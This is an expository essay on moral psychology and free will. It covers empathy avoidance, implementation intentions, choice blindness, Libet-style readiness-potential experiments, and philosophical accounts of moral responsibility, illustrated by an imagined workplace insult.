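In 2019 Cameron and colleagues had people choose, on each trial, between trying to share the feelings of a person in a photograph and doing something else, such as describing the person's appearance. Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants tended to avoid empathy. They also rated it as more effortful and more unpleasant than the alternative, and felt they were worse at it. When the researchers led participants to believe that they were good at empathy, the avoidance disappeared.

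Nobody had to give money in this task, so saving money cannot be the only reason people avoid empathy. The repeated result is strong evidence that people have preferences about when to empathise and act on them. It is weaker evidence about what they then felt, because people can try to share someone's sadness and fail. The researchers were also studying empathy rather than moral judgement. Still, a manager who never meets the staff he dismisses feels little for them partly because he stays away, and he may judge the dismissals more leniently than if he had met them.

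### If-then plans

A person who wants to react differently may forget to try when it matters. One remedy is to plan a response to a particular cue, in the form "if I encounter X, I will do Y". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls this an implementation intention. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that their students may have formed such plans, for example to choose the vegetarian option at lunch the next day.

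*Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* (Fine, 2006) describes an experiment in which Gollwitzer's team had people plan not to judge women, elderly people or homeless people by stereotypes. Those who made the plan did not show the usual signs that the stereotypes had come to mind. The theory is that making such a plan takes conscious effort but carrying it out does not, because a cue triggers the planned response.

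Plans may also work on disgust. In a 2009 study by Inge Schweiger Gallo and colleagues, people looked at unpleasant pictures, some of them bloody. Those who had planned to stay calm and relaxed if they saw blood reported less disgust than those who had only set themselves the goal of not being disgusted. An earlier meta-analysis of 94 tests by Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that if-then plans had a medium-to-large effect (d = 0.65) on whether people achieved their goals. Most of those goals had nothing to do with morality, so the result is weak evidence on whether a plan can change a moral reaction.

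The best test of how long the effects last concerned racial bias. In 2014 Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 ways of reducing white people's automatic preference for white faces, which they measured by how quickly people sorted faces and words. If-then plans were among those that worked. In 2016 the team tested nine of the methods, including if-then plans, on 6,321 people. All nine reduced the preference at first, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later.

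A single plan therefore seems to alter a reaction only briefly, though repeated practice could still have a lasting effect. A person trying to listen more fairly at work would presumably have to follow the plan in meeting after meeting, which is much harder to study than one session at a computer.

### Defending a view one never held

People also change their later reactions without meaning to. In the choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swapped participants' answers. The reasons participants then gave for the swapped answers could not explain their original choices, but could still influence later ones.

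Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this in 2014 with pairs of faces. When participants later saw a swapped pair again, they were more likely than usual to pick the face they had originally rejected. They seem to have come to prefer that face because they believed they had preferred it the first time.

In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect on political attitudes. They had 140 people rate their agreement with statements on current issues, then secretly moved some answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected only about half of these changes. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while another also gave reasons for them. When everyone rated the issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and the group that had given reasons had moved considerably further. The researchers found the same pattern in a second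 experiment with 232 people.

The comparison between the groups is useful because both saw false answers, so forgetting the original answer or trusting the form would affect both. The extra shift probably came from arguing for the new position. A reason that someone invents for an opinion may therefore influence what they think a week later, even though it played no part in forming the opinion it was meant to explain.

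This complicates the idea that post-hoc reasoning has no effect on the reasoner's own views. People who reason like lawyers, as Haidt puts it, may come to believe a case after arguing it often enough. This is hardly self-control, however, since the participants did not know that anyone was changing their minds. A week is also a short time, and the researchers measured attitudes on paper, not whether anybody voted, protested or treated another person differently.

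### Intuitions as the product of learning

If reasons can shape later judgements, some intuitions may result from earlier reasoning. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom made this argument against Haidt in 2003. They noted that people can change their emotional reactions by thinking about a situation differently, and can choose which situations they expose themselves to. A woman who decides that she has been too quick to look down on homeless people might volunteer at a shelter. After a year, her immediate reaction to a man asleep in a doorway may be concern, as a result of that choice.

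Haidt replied that his model allows for this kind of change, and that the disagreement is mostly about how often it happens. Pizarro and Bloom's argument shows that a quick judgement can result from earlier reasoning, but finding out how many do would require long-term studies of ordinary people.

Fine cites a study of prejudice in which more than 90% of people reported that they sometimes react to members of stereotyped groups in ways they think they shouldn't. This suggests that people often notice faults in their own intuitions, though correcting them is harder.

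In another experiment that Fine describes, people with little prejudice rated racist jokes while doing a second task. Those who had reported a gap between their reactions and their standards liked the jokes more when the second task was very distracting, presumably because they had less attention for checking themselves. Those who had reported no gap disliked the jokes just as much when distracted. Fine suggests that their disapproval may have begun as deliberate and become automatic. This is plausible, but the experimenters did not observe anyone making that change, and some of these people may never have found such jokes funny.

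In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2014) goes further and argues that learning makes intuitions intelligent. He treats the emotional system as a flexible learning system rather than a set of fixed reactions that situations trigger. In one of his examples, which Greene retells, a defence lawyer has presented strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury, though she can't say why. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling drew on what she had learned from years of watching juries but had never put into words.

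*Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) draws on research with rats. As a rat approaches a fork in a maze it knows, activity in its brain's map of the maze spreads forward along the possible routes, as if the rat were trying them out. While the rat rests, the map can even come to include short cuts the rat has never taken. An animal that learns this way can evaluate options it has not yet encountered. Railton thinks people acquire moral understanding through the same general kind of learning, building up expectations about what actions lead to and what sort of person would do them. This could let them go beyond the norms they grew up with.

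Railton supported his view with polls of his ethics students about new trolley cases. In one, you can save five workers by waving them off the track, but another man will see the wave, step onto the track and die. In the other, you can beckon a large man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Most students (87%) approved of waving, but only 42% approved of beckoning. Neither act involves pushing anyone, so alarm at physical force can't explain the difference. Railton suggested that people consider what an act reveals about the person who does it. Beckoning to someone invites trust, and 79% of the students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning the man.

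In *To beckon or not to beckon*, McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) noticed that the beckoned man's death is also the means of saving the five, while the man who misreads the wave dies as a side effect. They wrote extra versions so that each gesture could cause either kind of death, and gave all four versions to 305 students. The students were far more willing to act when the death was a side effect, and the choice of gesture made no difference.

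Their larger study, with 2,213 people, included a case in which a suicide bomber is about to board a crowded bus. You can save five passengers by shoving a large man onto the bomber, which will kill both men. Most people approved of the shove, including 56% of those who read a version in which the large man's death was the means of saving the others. So people do not always object to pushing someone to his death, and their intuitions depend on more of the situation than Greene's original distinction between personal and impersonal harm suggests.

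The results do not refute the dual-process model, however. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that using someone's death as a means may feel worse, and they did not measure emotion. People's trust in someone who took the action predicted whether they approved of it, as Railton would expect, but they may have trusted the person because they approved. The researchers also recorded people's judgements but could not observe intuitions forming, because each participant took part only once. To test Railton's theory of learning, researchers would need to give people different experiences and see whether their intuitions came to differ.

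Greene accepts that people learn many of their intuitions, but he thinks a learned intuition is reliable only if the learner has had feedback that rewards the right things and experience of cases like the ones she will have to judge. Fishing in the Caribbean, for example, is poor preparation for ice fishing in Manitoba. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* similarly argues that philosophers must still give reasons to trust their intuitions, even if sophisticated learning produced them.

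Greene's second condition is hardest to meet when groups disagree about morality. A boy whose family and friends despise the people across the river gets approval every time he shares their contempt, and he may learn contempt as thoroughly as another child learns kindness. He will get different feedback if he later moves across the river and makes friends there, but until then he has little reason to suspect that what he has learned is wrong.

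## Brain activity before a conscious decision

Some neuroscientists doubt that conscious decisions produce actions, because brain activity leading to a movement seems to begin before the person is aware of deciding to move. If they are right, a student who stops buying bacon after an ethics class may not be doing so because of a conscious decision. The best-known experiments are about moving a finger or a wrist, but *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* reports that Benjamin Libet, who ran the first of them, wrote that they revealed something that "may be applicable to all consciously intended acts", and perhaps to responsibility too.

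*Stimulus‐dependent deliberation process in left‐ and right‐handers* argues that if the brain has already begun to cause an act by the time a person decides on it, her reasons seem to have no influence on the act and only help her to explain it afterwards. Haidt allows that reasoning sometimes changes a verdict, but on this argument conscious reasoning would always come too late.

### Libet's clock

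In 1983 Libet and colleagues asked people to make a simple hand movement whenever they liked. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered in 1965. The build-up is hard to see before any single movement, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it.

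While they waited, participants watched a spot of light that circled a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After moving, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move.

*Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016) reports that the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it, a gap of about 350 milliseconds. *Volition and the Brain* gives an earlier average start of 635 milliseconds before the movement, with a range from 1,200 to 225. Libet concluded that the conscious urge could not have started the process, because a cause has to come before its effect.

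Later work has left the size of this gap in doubt. In *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) found results largely consistent with Libet's, but in their summary they call the evidence "remarkably thin" and the central time difference highly uncertain. Researchers at HSE University found that the experimental procedure can shift the reported time of an intention, according to Neuroscience News. People may also infer when they decided partly from when they moved.

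Instead of using a clock, some researchers have interrupted people at unpredictable moments and asked what they were aware of just then. *Probing for intentions* (2025) found that the early build-up of brain activity was unrelated to whether people said they were preparing to move. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) used this method with 51 people during a typing task, and its results suggest that conscious intentions begin to emerge roughly a second before the action. If so, Libet's clock may have measured only the last stage of becoming aware of an intention.

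### The power of veto

Libet proposed that people can consciously veto an urge once they become aware of it, until about 100 milliseconds before the movement. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* uses the example of an urge to hit someone. The urge may arise unconsciously, but the person can hold back, and others can blame him if he doesn't.

This would preserve only part of what people ordinarily mean by moral responsibility. It explains why someone might deserve blame for throwing a punch, but a woman who helps a stranger seems to deserve credit for more than not stopping herself.

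The veto could also have unconscious causes. *There Is No Free Won't* describes an experiment in which people chose whether to respond quickly or to delay. Their brain activity just before the instruction to decide helped to predict their choice, which makes it hard to treat the veto as a conscious power independent of earlier brain activity. But delaying a key press is much easier than stopping a punch, and earlier brain activity can influence a decision without settling it, just as tiredness makes parents more likely to snap at their children although they often hold back.

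### Predicting left or right

Libet's participants chose only when to move, so the build-up could not show which of several options a person would choose. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues gave people a choice between two buttons. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched a letter that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they chose the left or right button and pressed it immediately. They then indicated which letter was on the screen when they decided. In 88.6% of cases, the reported decision came in the last second before the press.

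The researchers trained software to recognise the patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried some information about the choice seven seconds before people reported making it. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of brain cells, so the real lead may have been as long as ten seconds.

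The predictions were not very accurate. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts their accuracy at 55–60%, compared with 50% for guessing. An early leaning towards one button would be enough to produce that result, even if the person could still easily choose the other. But scans are noisy, so poor predictions don't prove that the choice was still open.

The early activity may also have reflected conscious thought. In a control experiment, Soon and colleagues told people when to choose and had them press the button later. The frontopolar cortex carried information about the choice while people were consciously making it. In the main experiment, someone might have briefly thought "left this time" and not counted that as the decision.

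In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and again identified the frontopolar cortex as the first region to carry information about the choice. Using scalp electrodes, however, Jeay Bizot (2023) could not predict people's spontaneous choices until very close to the movement, although the build-up of activity began at least a second before it. Both results may be right, because scalp electrodes give much less detail about where activity occurs. In a press release on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the 2008 team said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision and had not yet investigated whether a person can reverse a decision the brain has prepared.

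### Random fluctuations and a threshold

Libet assumed that the start of the build-up marks an unconscious decision. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) suggests that it may not mark any particular event. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. If a person has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, the movement may happen when a random rise carries the activity over a threshold.

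In their model, activity changes in each short step of time by the following amount:

δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

The change in activity over each step equals a steady push minus a leak over that step, plus a random nudge. Here x is the current activity and Δt is the length of the step. I is the push towards moving, which comes from knowing that the experimenter expects a movement before long. The leak, kx, pulls the activity down more strongly the higher it gets. In the last term, ξ is a number drawn at random from a bell curve, and c sets how large the nudges tend to be. The movement follows when x crosses the threshold.

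Suppose that I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without the random nudges, activity would rise to 0.2, where the push and the leak balance, and stay there, so the person would never move. With the nudges, activity fluctuates around 0.2 until a run of upward nudges takes it past 0.3 and the person moves.

Averaging then makes random fluctuations in brain activity look like a plan. If the water level in a harbour rose and fell at random, and an inspector kept only the records from the minutes before the water spilled over the wall, every record would end with high water. Their average would show a steady rise towards each flood, because the inspector had discarded the times when the water rose just as much and then fell back. Researchers make the same selection when they average brain activity backwards from a movement.

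To test the model, Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's experiment. They chose the values for push, leak and threshold that best matched how long people waited before moving, then used those values to predict the shape of the readiness potential. The prediction closely matched the average recording from 14 people.

They also interrupted people at random times with a click that meant "move now". If activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage before the click was more negative when people responded quickly. The participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they did not know when it would come.

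On this account, the decision to move immediately occurs when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. On average, participants placed their urge to move 152 milliseconds before the movement, so awareness need not come after the decision. The model also allows for a veto after the threshold is crossed. Schurger and colleagues compare the crossing to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, when someone could still keep the last from falling by pulling out the one before it.

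The model removes Libet's main reason for thinking that the brain had decided half a second before people moved. It does not show that people consciously control when they move, because neither a random fluctuation nor an unconscious plan is a conscious choice.

Some later results suggest that the build-up is more than noise. Blignaut and van den Heever (2022), in *Prevalence of a Late Readiness Potential During a Deliberate Decision-Making Task*, cite a 2020 study that looked for similar build-ups at times when people did not move and found none. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain activity varied less from trial to trial before people acted on their own initiative, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction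 of action outcome*, found that the build-up before a button press reflected what people expected the press to produce.

The build-up may therefore involve some real preparation, but a person can prepare to act without having decided to. A driver who moves her foot to the brake as a child nears the kerb has prepared to stop, but she may still drive on if the child turns back.

### Choices between charities

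Soon's participants chose which button to press and Libet's chose when to move, but these choices had no consequences. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared such choices with ones that did. They recruited people who were active in their communities and asked them to rate 50 real non-profit organisations, some on opposite sides of disputes such as abortion and gun control. The participants then saw the organisations in pairs and pressed a left or right key.

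In some blocks, participants chose which of two organisations should receive $1,000. In others, both organisations would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The donations were real, although a lottery determined which choice would count. Participants took an average of 2.3 seconds over the choices that mattered and 1.0 second over the arbitrary ones. They chose the organisation they had rated higher 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% of the time when it did not.

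The readiness potential was clear before arbitrary choices and absent, or at least much weaker, before consequential ones. In the last second before the key press, 14 of the 18 people analysed showed a reliable build-up when the choice was arbitrary, compared with five when it mattered. A later signal from the brain's movement areas, which reflects preparation to move a specific hand, was the same in both conditions, so the difference does not seem to come from the movement itself.

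Maoz and colleagues explained this by adding a second accumulator to Schurger's model. In the second accumulator, how much the person values each organisation mainly drives activity to the threshold, and noise has little effect. Electrodes over the movement areas would then detect a build-up only when noise in those areas determines the choice.

Critics have objected that people had already settled their preferences while rating the organisations, so seeing a favourite on the left may simply have triggered a left press. Maoz and colleagues reply that 50 organisations make 1,225 possible pairs, far too many to memorise, and that people took longer to choose between organisations they had rated similarly. This is a good reply to the claim that people were not choosing at all, but much of the weighing may still have happened during the ratings, when the researchers were not looking for a readiness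 potential.

Studies by other teams have not found the same pattern. Pech, Caspar and colleagues, including Maoz, review three of these studies and add a fourth in *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025).

| Choice with something at stake | Comparison | People | Readiness potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which charity receives $1,000 | Both receive $500 | 18 | Absent or much weaker when it mattered |
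| Actions to save a fictional whale in a game | A game with no such goal | 41 | No significant difference |
| A 192-metre bungee jump | A one-metre jump | 2 | No significant difference |
| Which offender to convict or acquit | The same task, with no use for the answers | 24 | No significant difference in the late part |
| Which option earns more money | Options that earn nothing | 48 | Stronger when money was at stake |

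The study of offenders comes closest to testing a moral decision. Blignaut and van den Heever had people compare cases of theft, assault, rape and murder. In some blocks, participants believed that the cases were unsolved and that the experimenters would evaluate their answers. But the researchers filtered out slow changes in voltage, so they could test only the last part of the readiness potential, from about 300 milliseconds before the press. They could not test whether the earlier build-up, on which Libet's argument depends, comes before such decisions.

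The result with money is more of a challenge because it points in the opposite direction from the result with charities. But the statistical evidence for it was modest, and the task was different. People had to wait at least a second and then squeeze a handgrip. They squeezed harder when money was at stake, and earlier research had linked greater effort to a stronger readiness potential, so the extra build-up might partly reflect the harder squeeze.

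The claim that the readiness potential disappears when a decision matters now looks doubtful. Still, the potential changed with the stakes in two of these studies, though in opposite directions. Researchers therefore cannot assume that findings about arbitrary choices hold for important ones.

### From moving a finger to making a moral decision

Even a perfect record of brain activity in the last second before a movement would leave out most of what goes into a moral decision. A juror might listen to evidence for a week, argue with the other jurors for two days and then raise her hand to convict. Her brain may well begin preparing the movement before she is aware of starting it, but she reached her verdict through the earlier listening and arguing, much of which was conscious.

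*The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's own participants had also consciously agreed to move before any build-up began, and left only the exact timing open. *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) argues that the intentions people form at the start of such an experiment shape the later decision process. In this way, these intentions resemble the if-then plans people use to control their reactions.

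The experiments more closely resemble quick moral responses, such as snapping at a colleague or catching a stranger who trips, which can begin before the person has thought about them. But something prompts these responses, whereas Libet deliberately removed any reason to move at one moment rather than another. Someone who catches the stranger has a reason to move at that moment, even if they do not stop to think of it.

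Brain recordings during moral judgement are still rare. *Oscillatory Dynamics of Moral Decision-Making*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that some brain rhythms varied with how much was at stake in a dilemma, and that another strengthened as people approached their judgement. These changes, like the brain's early response to intentions, do not necessarily mean that people had already reached a verdict.

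Some brain activity must precede every decision, unless the mind works independently of the brain. Maoz and colleagues accept this for consequential choices too, and say that their results are not evidence that consciousness plays a larger part in those choices. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) adds that whether "we" decide depends on whether the word means only our conscious selves or our whole minds and bodies.

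A more important question is whether the earlier activity settles the decision regardless of what the person learns afterwards. Suppose researchers used a brain scan to predict, several seconds in advance, that a woman would donate to a charity, and before donating she learned that its director had stolen the money. If the earlier activity made her donate anyway, her conscious reasons would come too late to affect the decision. Neither Libet nor Soon tested this, because neither gave participants a new reason to choose differently once the early activity had begun.

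## What the evidence implies about choosing one's responses

A sceptic could combine the findings on emotion, stated reasons and brain activity into an argument that people do not choose their moral responses:

1. Moral judgements arise from automatic emotion.
2. The conscious reasons that people give for these judgements do not cause them.
3. A person chooses a response only if conscious reasons cause it.
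4. People therefore do not choose their moral responses.

The conclusion would hold even if unconscious rules, rather than emotions, produced moral judgements, because conscious reasons still would not have caused them. It depends much more on the claim that choosing requires conscious reasons. That is a philosophical view about what choosing is, so no experiment could establish it.

The evidence that automatic emotion produces moral judgements is mixed. Disgust at something unrelated has little or no effect on them, but patients whose brain injuries have blunted their guilt and empathy are more likely than other people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Emotion seems to affect some moral judgements, but nobody has shown that it produces most of them.

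Emotions also depend on what people believe. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) cites a study in which people felt little compassion for a student who had missed classes because she was away with friends, but readily sympathised with one who had been in a car accident. In *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, Mackenzie (2010) objects that Haidt and Greene, like the rationalists they criticise, treat emotions as automatic reactions that people can do little to control through reflection. Haidt could answer that a reaction can depend on someone's beliefs and still arise automatically.

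The claim that the reasons people give are never the causes of their responses is too strong. People who had chosen between flats could say fairly accurately how much each feature had mattered to them, although in a survey that secretly reversed people's answers, many argued fluently for opinions they had never held. A sceptic could still say, probably correctly, that people are seldom conscious of their reasons before a quick moral judgement appears. Whether that means they didn't choose their response depends on which response the sceptic has in mind.

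### An insult at work

Nadia is presenting her team's sales figures when a colleague, Owen, says in front of everyone that next time they should ask somebody who has read the report. Her "response" could mean her first reaction, the judgement she goes on to endorse, what she does, or her lasting tendency to react to insults as she does.

The Roman Stoic Seneca gave the classic account of how anger develops in *To Novatus on Anger*. He wanted to know whether anger is voluntary, because he thought reason could never defeat it if it arose against a person's will. He divided anger into three movements.

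The first movement is an involuntary shock at the impression of having been wronged. Seneca compares it to shivering under cold water or yawning when someone else yawns. Even the bravest soldier may turn pale as he puts on his armour. Nadia's face goes hot and she feels an urge to hit back, but in Seneca's view she isn't angry yet. The second movement involves the will. She thinks it is right to take revenge because Owen has wronged her. By the third, she has lost control and wants revenge whether or not it is right.

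In *Seneca's Defence First Movements as Answering Posidonius*, the historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji explains how recognising a reaction as involuntary could help someone stay calm. Nadia can tell herself that her hot face is only a shock and not yet an emotion. But this won't help much if she remains convinced that Owen has done her a terrible wrong, so she also needs to question whether anything bad has really happened to her.

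The Greek writer Plutarch accused the Stoics of inventing names to avoid admitting that they had emotions. When they wept or trembled, he said, they called it "bites" instead of distress. Nadia would probably agree with him and say that she was angry as soon as her face went hot. Seneca could accept her use of the word and still distinguish what happens to her from what she accepts as true.

Haidt's modern psychological model raises a harder problem, because the judgement that Owen deserves to suffer could appear in Nadia's mind as automatically as the blush. Ancient writers had a similar dispute. Hieronymus of Rhodes thought that anger begins too quickly for anyone to detect, but Plutarch disagreed. Scholars also disagree about what Seneca meant by the second movement. Sorabji takes it to be assent to the thought that revenge is right, while others think the person is still considering that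 thought.

A weaker version of Seneca's account can survive this problem. Nadia may not control whether the thought "he deserves it" occurs to her, but she may be able to reject it afterwards. Seneca says that judgement can remove what judgement produced. Whether she can reject the thought matters more to the sceptic's argument than whether there is a gap between the blush and the thought.

### Reaction, judgement, act and disposition

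The sceptic is right about Nadia's first reaction, because she can't decide not to blush. Seneca agrees that reason can't prevent the first shock, although he thinks practice and constant attention may weaken it.

She has more influence over the judgement she endorses. A minute later, she might remember that Owen talks like this to everyone, or that he had twice asked her about an error she never corrected. She could then conclude that he was rude but had a point. Haidt's model allows for this kind of private reflection, though he thinks it is rare.

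Fine describes an experiment that comes close to Nadia's situation. People angered by a film of a teenager being brutally beaten judged the defendants in unrelated negligence cases more harshly than people who had watched a neutral film, and took less account of mitigating circumstances. But angry participants who expected to have to explain their judgements to a researcher overcame this bias. Nadia may find it harder to correct for anger at Owen himself, because he has given her a reason to be angry.

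Correcting a judgement also seems to take attention. In another experiment that Fine describes, researchers brought certain personality traits to people's minds, then asked them to form an impression of someone. Only people who wanted to be accurate and were not also memorising digits kept the traits from influencing their impression. Experiments like this have often failed to replicate, so the result is weak evidence. If it is right, Nadia will judge Owen more fairly after the meeting than while she is trying to present her figures.

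She may still believe that Owen insulted her on purpose but decide to say nothing, or to speak to him privately. If she spends ten minutes writing an angry email to his manager, she has that time to notice a reason not to send it, whatever her brain does just before she clicks Send.

Having time to think doesn't guarantee that people will think honestly. May argues that people often rationalise before they act as well as afterwards. In one set of studies, participants could flip a coin to decide whether they or someone else would receive a benefit. About 90% of the flips supposedly favoured the person who made them, so some people must have fiddled the result. Those who fiddled it rated their behaviour as moral, unlike people who had not flipped the coin. May concludes that people want to be able to justify their actions to themselves, and will bend the facts to do so.

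If he is right, a bad reason can help cause an act. Nadia might not send the email if she thought of it as revenge, but might send it after persuading herself that someone has to stand up to Owen. The psychologist Daniel Batson, who ran the coin studies, interprets them less kindly, as evidence that people want to look moral to themselves without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. On either interpretation, people's conscious excuses seem to affect what they do, which is hard to reconcile with the view that conscious reasons never matter.

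Nadia's disposition to take offence is the hardest of the four to change quickly, but practice and changes in her circumstances may alter it over time. She first has to want to change it. May imagines a man who realises on a meditation retreat that he boasts and turns every conversation towards himself. May thinks this belief alone can produce a new desire to behave better. Followers of Hume would say the man must already have wanted to be a decent person. For Nadia, it may not matter who is right, because on either account what she learns about herself can affect how she tries to change.

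### Judgements that come from earlier reasoning

The sceptic might accept all this and still insist that Nadia's original judgement was not her choice, because she didn't reason her way to it. Sauer (2014), in *Educated Intuitions*, replies that a judgement can be automatic and still rest on reasons. When he cycles home from work, he unlocks the bike and leaves the car park without thinking. If someone asks him afterwards why he did so, he can say that he wanted to get home, and that was his real reason.

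Sauer proposes that if we would call a process rational when someone carries it out consciously and with effort, we should still call it rational once it has become an automatic habit. For example, Nadia may condemn Owen instantly because she decided years ago, while managing a team, that nobody should belittle a colleague in public.

This doesn't help with judgements that never had good reasons behind them. Sauer describes a man who comes to oppose torture because he has fallen in love with a woman who opposes it. The man says that torture violates human dignity, which may be true but is not why he changed his mind. Sauer's test is whether the man would reconsider if someone refuted the argument about dignity. If so, the reason now supports his view even though it did not produce it. If not, he is confabulating.

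One difficulty is that people often keep their moral decisions after reading reasons against them. Some may be right to do so, like the nurse who kept refusing to share a patient's results, so Sauer's test has to be applied case by case. The test shows that an automatic judgement can be rational, but not how many are. In *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions*, Sauer (2017) argues that reasoning helps maintain and correct intuitions as well as form them, so conscious influence over an intuition need not end with one decision made long ago.

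May goes further and argues that much reasoning is unconscious from the start. If a film opens with two people in separate rooms of the same home, both looking tired and angry, viewers can infer, without consciously going through the steps, that the couple have just had a fight. May thinks people reach many moral judgements in the same way, by unconsciously working out how much harm someone did and whether they meant to do it.

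In *What Is Sentimentalism?*, Kauppinen objects that May counts too much as inference. People can recognise a chair as furniture without first concluding that it resembles other furniture, and they may recognise wrongdoing just as directly. Kauppinen also distinguishes working out the facts from reaching a verdict. Nadia might infer that Owen meant to embarrass her, but concluding that he did wrong takes a further step, which Hume thinks feeling supplies.

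In *Defending optimistic rationalism*, May (2019) replies that his view can accommodate insights that critics think only a theory based on feeling can explain. That may not satisfy Kauppinen, who wants to know how people reason their way to moral principles. But the sceptic gains little from this dispute. Even if Nadia's verdict comes from a feeling, that feeling may depend on what she believes Owen intended, and may change if she learns she was wrong.

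The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defended a more demanding view in 2009. They argued that people can make real moral judgements only if they are able to shape and endorse their judgements through reflection, though they need not do so every time. Nadia's instant verdict can be a real moral judgement if she is able to step back and decide whether she stands by it.

But the standards Nadia uses when she steps back may be intuitions too. She might reject her anger as unfair because she feels, without being able to say why, that people deserve the benefit of the doubt. One reply to Fine's earlier work made this point and attributed moral rationality to communal debate instead. Communities argue about morality over long periods, and individuals learn the results from other people, much as they learn most of what they know about medicine. On this view, Nadia's belief in fairness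 could be well founded even if she never reasoned her way to it, depending on how well her community had argued about it.

### Responding to reasons without recognising them

Other philosophers think that control does not require conscious reflection. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Through this process, the person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. There must also be at least one possible situation in which the process would lead them to act differently because there was good reason to.

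Fischer and Ravizza do not require that the person could have acted differently. Suppose a neurosurgeon had secretly arranged to make Nadia send her email if she hesitated, but she sent it without hesitating. She couldn't have avoided sending it, yet she sent it for her own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza would ask what the process behind her decision would have led her to do without the neurosurgeon. If learning that Owen had been talking about someone else would have stopped her, she was responding to reasons even though her anger began automatically.

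An example from the philosopher Alfred Mele suggests that this standard is too low. A man is so afraid of leaving home that he won't go next door for his daughter's wedding, but he would run outside if the house were on fire. He would respond to one good reason, yet he hardly seems in control of staying at home. One possible answer is that a fire would cause such terror that a different process would take over. This is plausible, but it's hard to say when one process ends and another begins. Nadia might stop shouting if the chief executive walked in, but it isn't clear how much control that would show.

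The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's character Huckleberry Finn to argue that people can also respond to moral reasons without recognising them as moral. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner. He expects to feel guilty for not handing Jim over, but when he gets the chance, he finds that he can't do it. Arpaly argues that during their journey Huck has come to see Jim as a fellow human being and is responding to that fact. She thinks he deserves moral credit even though he is acting against his conscious moral principles.

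Kennett and Fine disagree with this kind of reading. They think Huck's real moral judgement was the one he could justify explicitly, and he regarded himself as weak for failing to act on it. They grant that sympathy often responds to good reasons, so a conflict between sympathy and principle should sometimes make a person reconsider the principle. Huck never does, so he falls short of their ideal.

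Arpaly can accept that Huck is a poor moral theorist, because her point concerns what moved him to act. If he spared Jim only because he was squeamish about violence, he deserves little credit. But if Jim's humanity moved him, he acted for the reason that made the act right. This is a serious problem for the sceptic's third premise, because an act that goes against all of a person's conscious reasons may be one of the best things they ever do. A sceptic could insist that Huck did not choose the act, but then choice matters less to praise and blame than it first appeared.

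### Owen's side of the story

Suppose Owen never speaks to male colleagues the way he spoke to Nadia, and does not realise this. He believes he was only criticising a poor presentation. Philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible for the sexism in his remark.

Neil Levy argues that people are responsible only for acts whose morally important facts they are aware of, though they need not know everything that caused the act. In Levy's view, consciousness makes information available to the whole mind, so a person can check it against everything they believe and value. Unconscious influences bypass most of these checks. Owen knew he was belittling someone in public, so he can be blamed for that. But he didn't know he was treating her differently because she was a woman, so Levy would not hold him directly responsible for the sexism.

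This view could excuse people who never look at themselves closely. Levy can answer that they may be indirectly responsible. If Owen ignored earlier complaints from two women, he can be to blame for remaining ignorant. But Arpaly's view of Huck suggests a deeper objection, that what people do without reflecting may express what they care about better than their stated principles do. Levy's position depends on unconscious processes being as cut off from the rest of the mind as he thinks.

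John Doris starts from the sceptic's evidence but reaches a different conclusion. He worries about "defeaters", causes of behaviour that the person would not accept as reasons for it. In one study that May cites, about twice as many shoppers helped a stranger get change for a dollar outside a bakery or coffee shop as outside a shop with no pleasant smell. Few helpers would have called the smell a reason to help. If such influences are common, people can seldom be sure that they acted for reasons they would accept.

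Doris thinks people can be agents despite this ignorance. They exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, and explaining themselves to one another helps them to do so, even when the explanations are inaccurate. Owen may be wrong when he says that he holds everyone to the same high standard. But once he has said it, a colleague can point out that he didn't criticise Tom's presentation, which was worse, and Owen may then treat people more equally.

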